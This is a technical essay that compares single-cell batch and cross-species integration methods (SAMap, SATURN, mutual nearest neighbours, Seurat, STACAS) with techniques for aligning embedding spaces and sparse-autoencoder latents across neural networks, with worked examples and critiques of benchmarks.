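Suppose a frog gene has two zebrafish counterparts, A and B, with sequence weights of 0.9 and 0.7. A zebrafish cell has 0 molecules of A and 8 of B. In the first round, the estimate for the frog gene is (0.9 × 0 + 0.7 × 8)/1.6 = 3.5. After the first matching of cells, it turns out that the frog gene correlates at 0.1 with A and at 0.8 with B. The estimate rises to (0.1 × 0 + 0.8 × 8)/0.9 ≈ 7.1, and the next matching of cells relies mostly on B. (SAMap also rescales the weights, which would remove A almost completely.)

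SAMap linked 26 of the 27 pairs of cell types that biologists expected to match between frog and zebrafish embryos, based on development. It also found 565 genes whose expression followed a paralogue in the other species much more closely than the orthologue. An analysis restricted to orthologues would have paired these genes by ancestry and missed the paralogues with more similar expression.

SAMap computes the gene weights from the cell matches and the cell matches from the gene weights, so an early mistake could reinforce itself. Tarashansky and colleagues checked this by aligning the cells with only one-to-one orthologues, and still recovered 70% of the substitutions. The cell matches were similar but weaker. For this pair of species, most of SAMap's success seems to come from how it links neighbourhoods of cells rather than from the richer gene graph. When the team deleted a cell type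 from one atlas, the type it had matched in the other atlas usually attached weakly to a related type.

### Protein language models as a source of shared columns

Rosen and colleagues' method, SATURN, replaces the gene graph with a protein language model. This neural network, trained on hundreds of millions of protein sequences, turns each gene's protein into a vector. Proteins with similar functions tend to get similar vectors, whichever species they come from. SATURN clusters the vectors from all species together, and each cluster centre becomes a *macrogene*, a column shared by all species.

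A gene's starting weight for a macrogene depends only on its rank *r* by distance from the centre:

$$w = 2\left[\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{r}+1\right)\right]^2$$

The nearest gene gets a weight of about 0.96 and the tenth nearest 0.02. To compute a cell's value for a macrogene, SATURN takes the weighted sum of the cell's log counts and normalises it. It then trains a network on these values, while also adjusting the gene weights, to push different cells of one species apart and pull similar cells of different species together.

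To test SATURN, the team trained a classifier on zebrafish cell types and applied it to frog cells. It classified 85.8% of them correctly, more than double the accuracy with SAMap. The maximum possible was 93%, because some frog cells have no zebrafish counterpart. But SATURN needs cell labels or clusters within each species as input, and it failed to align very rare types such as germline cells, of which the frog data had only 33. Its macrogenes also aren't always shared between species in practice. Among those that best distinguished each cell type, 35% had strong weights for genes of only one species.

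Nobody appears to have applied SAMap or SATURN to the features of neural networks. An analogue of SATURN would have a language model describe each latent, then turn the descriptions into vectors and cluster them. This proposal is supported only by argument, and any errors in the descriptions would carry over into the clusters.

### How far apart the species can be

The benchmark by Song and colleagues tested 28 strategies: nine general integration algorithms, each combined with three ways of mapping genes, plus SAMap. Its 16 tasks covered the pancreas, hippocampus, heart and whole embryos, and used cell types with clear one-to-one counterparts. The overall score gave 40% weight to how well the species mixed and 60% to how well biological differences were preserved. SAMap's output didn't suit this scoring, so the team assessed it separately.

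The algorithm mattered more than the gene mapping. On human and mouse pancreas, the easiest task, overall scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.94. The neural networks scVI and scANVI and two versions of the Seurat toolkit balanced the two goals best. Including duplicated genes made little difference to the scores in most tasks, but it helped with frog and zebrafish embryos, where such genes are common.

To study the effect of evolutionary distance, Song and colleagues started with human and macaque hearts and added mouse, frog and zebrafish one at a time. The species kept mixing about equally well, but the scores for preserving biological differences fell. They also measured how much accuracy a classifier lost in telling a species' cell types apart after integration. With one version of Seurat, accuracy held up for the three mammals, dropped somewhat with frog and dropped across the board with zebrafish.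 The mixing scores alone would not have revealed this loss. Song and colleagues conclude that researchers can still integrate mammals with non-mammals to transfer known labels, but not to look for new clusters.

Distance may not be the only cause, because the frog and zebrafish hearts were also measured on a different platform from the mammalian ones. A newer benchmark, *Systematic benchmarking and optimal strategy selection of cross-species integration methods* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), avoids much of this problem but covers a narrower range of species. It uses hippocampus data from seven mammals, six of them measured with the same technology. scANVI again came first, and scores fell once the number of species exceeded five. Scores for SAMap and SATURN held steady as distance grew, though the team had to fill in some missing metrics for these two methods from similar cases.

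Comparisons by a method's own developers call for some caution. Tarashansky and colleagues reported that Seurat and Harmony, another popular algorithm, barely aligned the frog and zebrafish embryos, and Rosen and colleagues reported the same of Harmony and scVI. But Song and colleagues found that Seurat, Harmony and scVI all improved on the unintegrated data in their own frog and zebrafish test. Different gene lists and settings may explain the conflict.

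### Comparing distances when no columns correspond

If two datasets have no columns in common, we can still compare the distances within each. Two concepts that are close together in one network may also be close in another, whatever the neurons are. The *Gromov-Wasserstein distance* turns this into an optimisation problem. Séjourné, Vialard and Peyré (2021), in *The Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein Distance*, give a general form, which for a finite set of points and squared differences becomes

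$$\min_{T}\;\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\left(D^X_{ik}-D^Y_{jl}\right)^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{kl}$$

Here *D*ˣ holds the distances between points in the first dataset and *D*ʸ those in the second. *T*ᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that point *i* sends to point *j*. Each point must send or receive exactly its own share, and the shares in each dataset add up to 1. Séjourné and colleagues also define an unbalanced version that relaxes this requirement. A match is penalized if it pairs two points that are close together in one dataset with two that are far apart in the other.

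Suppose one model has vectors for "bridge", "tunnel" and "ferry", and the other has three unlabelled vectors, *u*, *v* and *w*.

| First model | Distance | Second model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge–tunnel | 3 | *u*–*w* | 3 |
| bridge–ferry | 4 | *u*–*v* | 4 |
| tunnel–ferry | 5 | *v*–*w* | 5 |

Each point has a share of 1/3. Matching "bridge" with *u*, "tunnel" with *w* and "ferry" with *v* reproduces all three distances, so the cost is 0. If we swap "bridge" and "tunnel", two of the distances are off by 1. Each pair of points appears twice in the sum with a weight of 1/9, so the cost is 2 × (1 + 1)/9 ≈ 0.44. The other four matches have at least as high a cost, so the distances alone identify the concepts.

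Now suppose that "bridge" and "tunnel" are both at a distance of 5 from "ferry", and that *u* and *w* are both 5 from *v*. Swapping "bridge" and "tunnel" no longer changes any distance, so both matches fit perfectly and we can't tell from the data which is right. If all three distances were equal, all six matches would tie. A network that represented the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle would have fourteen perfect matches with another such network, one for each rotation and reflection. Adding points usually breaks such ties, but when two matches are nearly tied, noise can determine which one fits better.

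Ties also show why the problem is hard to solve. In the second example, if we send half of "bridge" to *u* and half to *w*, and do the same for "tunnel", the cost is 2. The problem is not convex, since the average of two perfect matches is a bad match, and an algorithm that improves its answer step by step can get stuck. Séjourné and colleagues note that the problem is closely related to quadratic assignment, which is NP-hard in general, though approximate methods often work in practice.

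### What two networks have in common

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model share the whole activation space. A fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so their activation spaces are roughly the same, and how much they differ depends on the training.

As a baseline, Jha and colleagues took vectors from one text-embedding model and, without changing them, searched for the nearest vector from another. For most pairs of models, this worked no better than chance. But for GTE, Stella and E5, it found the right passage among 8,192 candidates at least 99% of the time. All three models are built on BERT, an older language model, so they probably started from the same or similar weights and kept the same coordinates through very different training.

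Models with unrelated architectures may have different numbers of neurons. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that only the inputs stay constant from one model to another. Language models can differ even in how they receive the same input, because their tokenizers split text differently. If one tokenizer keeps "ferryboat" as a single token and another splits it into "ferry" and "boat", the two models' activation vectors don't match one to one. Researchers can compare the vectors at the end of each word, or one vector per passage, but either choice loses some detail.

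Bangachev and colleagues measured how often two models agree on an input's nearest neighbours. Agreement usually increased when they replaced the models' vectors with SAE activations, so SAE features may be better common coordinates than neurons. Agreement also increased when they subtracted each model's average vector and rescaled the results to unit length. Models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which suggests that a rare concept will be harder to align even if both models have it.

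### Maps built from shared inputs

When both models accept the same inputs, a researcher can fit a map between them. The two models' activation vectors for *n* texts form matrices **X** and **Y**, with one row per text, and least squares gives the matrix **W** that minimises ‖**XW** − **Y**‖². *Linear stitching* tests this map by running the first model up to the chosen layer, multiplying its activations by **W**, and running the second model's remaining layers on the result. If the combined network performs almost as well as the second model alone, the map preserves the information those later layers use.

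A linear map between two spaces of 768 dimensions has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, so it can fit noise if there are too few texts. It can also stretch a direction that the first model barely uses until it matches an important one in the second. A stricter test allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. If **X**ᵀ**Y** has the singular value decomposition **UΣV**ᵀ, the best such map is **W** = **UV**ᵀ. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reports that several teams have connected vision and language models with linear or orthogonal maps. Such a map is evidence that two spaces hold similar information in a similar arrangement, but it doesn't pair individual latents.

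Relative representations avoid fitting a map at all. Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a list of reference inputs, or anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to them. If *e*(*x*) is a model's vector for input *x* and the anchors are *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the new coordinates are

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\;\ldots,\;\cos(e(x),e(a_k))\big)$$

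Suppose one model represents an input as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines between the input and the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second model rotates this arrangement by 90 degrees and doubles its size, which puts the input at (−8, 6) and the anchors at (0, 2) and (−2, 0). The cosines, which are the input's relative coordinates, are still 0.6 and 0.8, even though each neuron's activation for the input has changed.

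The technique lets researchers attach the decoder of one network to the encoder of another without training them together. It only cancels rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, so it fails if one model stretches some directions more than others. Moschella and colleagues list how to choose anchors as an open question. If every anchor were about animals, for example, "bridge" and "tunnel" might have almost the same coordinates. The technique also relies on anchors that are already known to match across networks, while single-cell biologists have to infer which cells match.

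### Translation without shared inputs

Jha and colleagues built vec2vec for an attacker who has only a database of vectors. It learns from two models' sets of vectors, which have no text in common. Small networks convert each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into either model's space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to produce vectors they can't distinguish. The translator must also recover the original vector after converting it to the shared space and back, and after translating it to the other model's space and back.

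The last requirement is that translation preserve the dot products between vectors. This is close to the idea behind Gromov-Wasserstein and has the same weakness. If "bridge" and "tunnel" were perfectly interchangeable, a translator that swapped them would satisfy every requirement, because translating back would undo the swap.

Real embeddings seem to have few such symmetries. The team trained vec2vec on a million passages per model, drawn from a collection of user queries and Wikipedia answers. For the 20 translations among five text models, the right vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time. Gromov-Wasserstein did far worse on the unrelated models, even though it had access to the candidates. Its average rank for the right vector was between about 2,660 and 3,890, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing.

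The translators worked less well on other kinds of text. On medical records, the one from GTR to E5 found the right vector only 1% of the time, and the right vector's average rank was about 1,414. Both training sets also came from the same collection, so they contained the same topics in about the same proportions. This is like integrating two single-cell batches with the same mix of cell types, which is the easy case. Training was also unstable, and the team kept the best of several runs.

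Later work replaced the adversarial training with simpler steps. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) uses linear transformations, and GeoWarP, by Schnaus and colleagues, builds on this by looking for a single rotation. GeoWarP groups each model's vectors into 30 clusters and finds the pairing of clusters that best preserves the similarities between them. It does this 30 times on random samples and averages the results to get a first guess. Then it alternates between pairing individual vectors under the current rotation and computing the best rotation for those pairs. SAMap has a similar structure, with gene weights in place of the rotation.

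Schnaus and colleagues tested GeoWarP on the harder problem of aligning image models with text models. They measured the fraction of candidates closer than the true match, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and mini-vec2vec 0.223, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. With 1,000 captions to choose from, a score of 0.154 means the correct caption ranks about 154th. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006.

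So the alignment is real but coarse. It was enough to sort small photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, although neither model had seen a matched image and caption. An interpretability researcher who wants to match individual features would need much finer alignment. A few known pairs help a great deal. Schnaus and colleagues also found that the quality of the cluster matching mattered more than any other part of the algorithm. The poor Gromov-Wasserstein results from Jha and colleagues may therefore reflect the difficulty of the optimisation as much as a lack of shared geometry.

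### Two cell models compared through gene annotations

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (March 2026), Kendiukhov connected the two fields by comparing Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on single-cell data. These models work much like language models, but their tokens are genes and each input is a cell. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of both models and found 82,525 active latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

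The comparison uses biological databases as common coordinates. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether a known process or pathway was overrepresented among them. About 52% of Geneformer's latents and 31% of scGPT's received at least one annotation. The rest can't be placed in these coordinates, much as genes without a one-to-one orthologue are left out of a shared expression matrix. Two latents with the same annotation may also differ, since a label such as "cell cycle" covers many genes.

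Kendiukhov grouped latents that tend to be active together, found an average of 7.8 groups per layer in Geneformer and 6.3 in scGPT, and argues that biology determines this number more than the model does. The evidence is weak, because the same clustering algorithm at the same resolution could produce similar numbers from different features. The differences between the models are also hard to interpret, because Geneformer's main SAEs were trained on a single leukaemia cell line and scGPT's on immune, kidney and lung cells. In another test, removing a latent from Geneformer mostly affected the genes in its annotation, while scGPT showed no such effect. But the scGPT test used a placeholder value of 1.0 for every gene's expression, so the contrast may be a batch effect.

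The atlas doesn't pair individual latents across the two models, although the data to do so seem to exist. Kendiukhov ran the same 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells through both models, and both use genes as tokens. Correlating the two models' latents over the cell-gene pairs that both processed would show which latents match.

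## Anchor pairs and mutual nearest neighbours

An *anchor pair* is a pair of items, one from each of two datasets, that a researcher assumes correspond and uses to align the rest. Sometimes the experiment's design determines the anchors. Relative representations rely on this, since both models receive the same inputs. Biologists can similarly add cells from one cell line to every sample, so that any difference between those cells in two batches must come from the measurement. A package in Bioconductor, a collection of open-source genomics software, can estimate the batch effect from these control cells alone and correct all the other cells.

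Most datasets have no control cells, so biologists infer the anchors from the measurements. Interpretability researchers nearly always infer anchors for latents the same way, but they can use shared texts as anchors when aligning activation spaces.

### From pairs of cells to a correction

Older methods such as limma and ComBat remove the average difference between batches, so they can fail when the mix of cell types differs. Haghverdi, Lun and colleagues (2018), in a paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, compare individual cells instead. Their method has six steps:

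1. Divide each cell's expression vector by its length. If the chemistry missed half the molecules of every gene in a cell, the cell still gets the same vector.
2. For each cell in batch 1, find the *k* nearest cells in batch 2, and do the same in the other direction.
3. Keep every pair of cells in which each is among the other's *k* nearest. These are the *mutual nearest neighbours* (MNN).
4. Subtract the batch 1 cell from the batch 2 cell in each pair, which gives one estimate of the batch effect per pair.
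5. For each cell in batch 2, average these estimates, with more weight on pairs that are close to the cell.
6. Subtract the average from the cell. The merged data become the reference for the next batch.

The weights in step 5 follow a Gaussian curve. If pair *l* has the difference **v**ₗ and its batch 2 cell is at **y**ₗ, the correction for a cell at **y** has the form

$$\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{y}) = \frac{\sum_l w_l\,\mathbf{v}_l}{\sum_l w_l}, \qquad w_l = e^{-\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{y}_l\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

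where σ sets how far a pair's influence reaches. The smoothing lets the correction vary from one cell type to another, and on pancreas data this removed the batch effect better than a single shift for all cells. It also gives a correction to cells that have no partner. A cell type found only in batch 2 moves with its nearest paired neighbours, whether or not their shift is right for it.

Haghverdi and colleagues simulated two batches of three cell types, with proportions of 20%, 30% and 50% in one and 5%, 65% and 30% in the other. Only MNN correction produced three clusters with the batches mixed in each. When both batches had the same proportions, limma and ComBat did just as well. In a test on real blood samples, they merged a set of T cells with a much larger mixture of immune cells, and 4,446 of the 4,459 T cells were grouped with the T cells in that mixture. However, *Batch correction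 methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (Antonsson and Melsted, 2025) lists MNN among three methods that often alter the data considerably.

### What the method assumes

MNN correction assumes that the batches share at least one cell population, that the batch effect is almost at right angles to the differences between cell types, and that its variation is much smaller than those differences. An invented example with two genes, *k* = 1, one point per cell type and no normalisation shows how these assumptions work.

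Batch 1 contains type A at (0, 0) and type B at (4, 0). Batch 2 contains type A and a new type, C. Without a batch effect they would be at (0, 0) and (9, 0), but a shift of (0, 3) puts them at (0, 3) and (9, 3). The distances are:

| | A in batch 2 | C in batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A in batch 1 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| B in batch 1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The two A's are each other's nearest neighbours. B's nearest neighbour is also batch 2's A, but that A is closer to batch 1's A. C's nearest neighbour is B, but B is closer to batch 2's A. The two A's are therefore the only mutual pair, and the difference between them gives the correction (0, −3), which moves batch 2's A to (0, 0) and C to (9, 0), their correct positions. Matching the batch averages would have given a correction of (−2.5, −3) and left the two A's 2.5 apart.

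If the shift is (4, 0) instead, batch 2's A lands on batch 1's B, and C moves to (13, 0). Batch 2's A and batch 1's B are then mutual nearest neighbours at a distance of zero, so the estimated batch effect is zero and an analyst would label batch 2's A cells as B. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because the data would look identical if there were no batch effect and batch 2 contained B and an unknown type at (13, 0).

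The direction of the shift matters more than its length. If the shift **w** is at exactly right angles to all differences between cell types, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{y}+\mathbf{w})\|^2 = \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{w}\|^2$$

for the biological positions **x** and **y** of any two cells. Every squared distance grows by the same amount, so the nearest neighbours stay the same even if the shift is enormous. A shift along the line from A to B is harmless only while it is shorter than 2, half the distance between them.

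Haghverdi and colleagues argue that right angles are common in high dimensions. If the biology in a dataset of 2,500 genes occupied ten dimensions, only about 0.4% of a random shift's squared length would fall inside them. But this calculation assumes a random shift, and batch effects aren't random. For example, if rough handling of the tissue switches on stress genes, the shift points in the same direction as a real difference between stressed and healthy cells. The team also found that most of the angles between the estimated batch vectors and the main directions of variation in the data were close to 90°. This check is weaker than it seems, because the vectors come from the inferred pairs. In the example with the (4, 0) shift, the estimated vector is zero, so it has no angle to check.

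Real populations are clouds of cells, so if the shift is slightly off a right angle, pairs may form only between cells on the facing edges of two clouds. The correction then brings those edges into contact and leaves the clouds side by side. The Marioni Lab, which developed the method, calls this "kissing". Its faster version, fastMNN, flattens each batch along the average batch vector before correcting it, so that the clouds have no width in that direction. Losing a large share of the variance in this step suggests that it removed biological variation too. A larger *k* (the default is 20) also helps, but if *k* exceeds the size of the smallest population, cells start to pair with the wrong type.

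The flattening can do damage when there is no batch effect to remove. The average batch vector is then close to zero and points in an arbitrary direction, and the Marioni Lab warns that this direction may be a biological one.

### Why there is always a pair

The method assumes a shared population but can't detect when there isn't one, because any two datasets contain at least one mutual pair. If *x* in the first dataset and *y* in the second are the closest pair of cells across the two datasets, then no cell in the second is closer to *x* than *y* is, and no cell in the first is closer to *y* than *x* is, since either would form a closer pair. So *x* and *y* are mutual nearest neighbours. If several pairs tie for the shortest distance, the argument applies to each of them, subject to how the search breaks ties.

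The proof doesn't use anything about cells, so it holds for liver and brain samples, for the dictionaries of unrelated networks and for random numbers. For example, if batch 1 contained only B at (4, 0) and batch 2 only C at (9, 3), the two would pair, and the correction (−5, −3) would move C exactly onto B, which would look like a perfect integration.

False pairs also appear when the batches share some populations. In a test by Tran and colleagues, two batches of dendritic cells had two types in common, but only one batch contained the CD1C type and only the other contained the similar CD141 type. The original MNN method, fastMNN and two versions of Seurat merged CD1C and CD141 into one cluster. Harmony and LIGER, which don't use MNN pairs, mostly kept them apart.

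A minimum similarity can prevent some of these pairs by excluding best matches that are still too weak. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked whether a cosine of 0.7 is strict enough for SAE latents. They took two dictionaries from different seeds and rotated one at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached 0.7, which is unsurprising in 512 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. The threshold therefore rules out matches between unrelated dictionaries, but not matches between similar but distinct concepts, like the two types of dendritic cell.

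### How Seurat and STACAS reject bad anchors

Stuart, Butler and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensive integration of single-cell data*, built the third version of Seurat around MNN pairs, which they call anchors. They first change the coordinates in which the search takes place. With genes as rows and cells as columns, and after standardising the values, they multiply the two datasets to get a matrix of similarities between every cell in one and every cell in the other:

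$$K = X^{\mathsf T} Y = \Gamma \Lambda \Delta^{\mathsf T}$$

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of *K*. The leading columns of Γ give new coordinates for the cells of the first dataset, and those of Δ do the same for the second. This simplified form of canonical correlation analysis emphasises groups of genes that vary together in both datasets and gives little weight to technical differences that affect only one. The search for neighbours can therefore succeed even when the batch effect is about as large as the differences between cell types. Seurat rescales each cell's coordinate vector to length one, then searches for mutual nearest neighbours with *k* = 5.

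Seurat then returns to the original expression values of the 200 most informative genes and drops an anchor unless the reference cell is among the 200 nearest neighbours of its partner. This removes pairs that only look similar in the new coordinates. Seurat also scores each remaining anchor by finding each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in each dataset and counting the overlap between the two cells' lists. If an alpha cell's nearest neighbours in the second dataset are mostly alpha cells, an anchor from that cell to a beta cell will get a low score.

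The correction for a cell *c* uses its 100 nearest anchors, with weights that start from

$$D_{c,i} = \left(1 - \frac{d(c,a_i)}{d(c,a_{100})}\right) S_i$$

where *d* is the distance to an anchor and *S*ᵢ is the anchor's score. Suppose one anchor has a score of 0.8 and is half as far away as the hundredth. It gets 0.4. Another is five times closer but has a score of 0.2, and it gets only 0.18. Seurat then transforms these values and scales them to add up to 1.

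To test this, Stuart and colleagues removed one cell type from each of eight datasets of pancreatic cells. The integrated result hardly changed. When they compared anchors with known cell types, wrong anchors were much rarer than right ones and had lower scores. They also integrated two mouse atlases that shared 12 tissues, and the six tissues found in only one atlas stayed separate.

The score helps with isolated mistakes, but not with an error that a whole population shares. If every CD1C cell is closest to a CD141 cell, their neighbourhoods agree and the wrong anchors score highly. This probably explains why Seurat merged the two types in the test by Tran and colleagues.

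Catching such errors takes information from outside the expression data. Andreatta, Hérault and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised integration of single-cell transcriptomics data*, use cell-type labels in STACAS, a method built on Seurat. If the two cells of an anchor have different labels, STACAS rejects the anchor with a probability set by how far the user trusts the labels. It never rejects an anchor because a label is missing, so an analyst can label only the obvious cells. The surviving anchors get a score of roughly

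$$\text{score} \approx p^{0.8}\, s^{0.2}$$

where *s* is Seurat's neighbourhood score and *p* measures how similar the two cells are. Seurat's score alone would give a distant pair full weight if the neighbourhoods agreed, whereas here similarity counts for more.

The benchmark compared 11 tools on four tasks, with 20% of the labels shuffled and 15% missing. On pancreas data with a balanced mix of cell types, labels gave no advantage. As Andreatta and colleagues made the mix less balanced, Seurat's performance dropped sharply and STACAS with labels performed better. STACAS also tolerated wrong labels much better than scGen, another method that uses labels. These are the developers' own tests, though they took care to avoid the common mistake of giving a method the correct labels and then grading it on them, which makes it look better than it is.

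Andreatta and colleagues also suggest using the integrated data to improve the labels and then integrating again. They did this for 11,021 T cells from 20 tumour samples, and the second round separated the subtypes better. Repeating the process could entrench an early mistake, because the method would reject anchors that contradict a wrong label.

A version of STACAS for SAE latents would reject a pair if independently written descriptions of the two latents disagreed. This idea is supported only by reasoning, not by experiments. The check would help with pairs like "mild praise" and "strong praise", which can have identical directions, but it would miss most errors when descriptions are as vague as "punctuation".

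### Hubs

In high-dimensional data, a few items, called *hubs*, are often among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data, where they are moderately close to almost everything. For example, a program that translates words by matching English and French word vectors may choose the same French word for hundreds of English ones.

Requiring mutual neighbours limits the harm, because a hub can belong to at most *k* pairs. But items left out of those pairs don't get another partner in place of the hub. With *k* = 1, if the right French word came second to a hub for "ferry", "ferry" would be left unmatched, and a researcher looking for missing concepts would count it as missing.

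Conneau, Lample and colleagues proposed a correction in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017). *Cross-domain similarity local scaling* (CSLS) reduces the similarity of two items according to how close each is to the other dataset in general:

$$\text{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r(x) - r(y)$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the average cosine between *x* and its nearest neighbours (usually ten) in the other dataset, and *r*(*y*) is the same for *y*. Suppose "ferry" has a cosine of 0.65 with a hub and 0.60 with the right word, and *r* is 0.50 for "ferry", 0.62 for the hub and 0.35 for the right word. The hub then scores 1.30 − 0.50 − 0.62 = 0.18 and the right word scores 1.20 − 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.35, so "ferry" is matched with the right word.

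It is unclear whether SAE latents need this. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries from different seeds, choosing the best match for each latent and forcing one-to-one pairs produced sets of matched latents that overlapped by 98%. If many latents had shared the same hubs as their best matches above the threshold, the one-to-one rule would have changed the set more. Hubs may matter more between different models, where similarities are lower and wrong candidates score closer to the right one.

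CSLS could even make matching worse. Lim and colleagues measured how crowded each latent is by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents recurred most reliably across seeds, although the researchers had expected isolated ones to. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation, so these weren't accidental matches to a nearby direction. Agreement was highest among the most crowded latents. If two dictionaries are crowded in the same places, a fixed cutoff on CSLS would penalise the latents that are most likely to have a true counterpart.

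### Mutual neighbours between a network and its pruned copy

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applies MNN to real SAE dictionaries. It uses only the pair search, because two SAEs on similar networks have no batch vector to subtract. The pairs are the final result, so no later averaging dilutes a false one.

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. The team pruned three small language models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using two techniques. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda multiplies each weight by the typical size of its input and removes those with the smallest product. For each original or pruned model, the team trained three to five TopK SAEs with different seeds. Their main measure is the share of latents in one dictionary that have a mutual nearest neighbour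 in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, this share was only 1.1% to 3.9%. Between the original (dense) model and a pruned one, it was usually far higher:

| Model | Weights removed | Matched after Wanda | Matched after magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
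| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 17.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 79.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 71.1% | 51.1% |

Rarely active latents survived pruning best. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest latents to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent latents represent generic information spread over many shared weights, so pruning is more likely to disturb them.

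They also take the large gap between the two kinds of comparison as confirmation that they are measuring the effect of pruning, not noise between SAEs. But strangely, two dictionaries for the same network almost never match, while dictionaries for two different networks usually do. Changing the network can't make its dictionary easier to reproduce, so something else must make the dense and pruned SAEs match.

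The likely cause is a shared seed. Borobia and colleagues write that all comparisons between conditions use seed 0 as the reference. If the pruned model's SAE also used seed 0, latents with the same index in the two dictionaries started from the same random direction, so the dictionaries would have matched perfectly before any training. A high match rate would then partly reflect how little the latents moved during training, and the match rates between different seeds would be the wrong baseline.

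Other experiments show how strongly shared initialisation can affect agreement. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures the share of latents in one SAE that have a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For SAEs with different initialisations, the share rose during training to 19.8%. For a pair with the same initialisation that differed only in the order of the data, it fell to 30.0% as training eroded the agreement they had started with. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which are designed to be more reproducible, was an artefact of shared initialisation.

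Shared initialization could also explain the result for rare latents. A TopK SAE mostly updates a latent on inputs that activate it, so a rare latent probably stays closer to its initial direction. It would then match its counterpart regardless of how pruning changed the network. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite pattern across different seeds, with frequent latents being more consistent.

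The test would compare the dense model's SAE from one seed with the pruned model's SAE from another. Borobia and colleagues have already trained the SAEs it needs, but the match rate would probably be below 4%, so an effect of pruning would be hard to detect. They used only 1.5 million distinct tokens, repeating each about 27 to 55 times. Lim and colleagues trained on up to a billion tokens with the same number of active latents, and about 64% of latents recurred in both of the other seeds, although a shared data order may have raised that figure. SAEs trained for that long would give a more useful baseline.

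Two other results suggest that the match rate is a poor guide to how well the network works. At 20% sparsity, Wanda preserved more of Gemma 3's latents than magnitude pruning did, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 64 to 286. Magnitude pruning raised it to only 94. And when latents were removed one at a time, removing the best-matched ones affected the model's output almost as much as removing the worst-matched ones. This second result is hard to interpret because the procedure replaces the network's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. If the comparison is with the untouched model, the reconstruction error would affect every latent's score and could hide the differences between them.

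Using one dictionary for both models provides anchors by design. Latent 17, for example, then has the same direction in each model, and a researcher only has to check whether it is still active on the same inputs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that the original model's SAE works on a compressed model with a slight loss. Borobia and colleagues ran publicly released SAEs for the dense Gemma models on the pruned versions. With half of Gemma 3's weights removed by Wanda, the unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. But the pruned model had a perplexity of about 34,000, so it had almost lost the ability to predict text. A dictionary can therefore describe a network's activations well even when the network no longer uses them properly.

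## Unequal population sizes and transport that must match everything

Anchor methods can leave cells unpaired, but *optimal transport* pairs every cell. Its result therefore depends on how many cells of each type there are, and these numbers are rarely the same across batches.

### Shrinking one cell type at a time

*Characterizing the impacts of dataset imbalance on single-cell data integration* (2024), by Hassaan Maan and colleagues, reports 2,600 integrations with five popular methods across varying mixes of cell types. Imbalance significantly changed the results of every later analysis they tried, including clustering, cell-type classification and the ranking of marker genes.

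In *The differential impacts of dataset imbalance in single-cell data integration*, Maan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier round of 1,600 runs. They started with blood from two healthy donors, which two centres had processed with different chemistry. From each batch they kept 400 cells of each of six types, so the batches were balanced. In half the runs, they randomly picked one cell type in one batch and either cut it to 10% or removed it. The other runs were controls. They integrated the batches with Seurat, Harmony, scVI, Scanorama and BBKNN.

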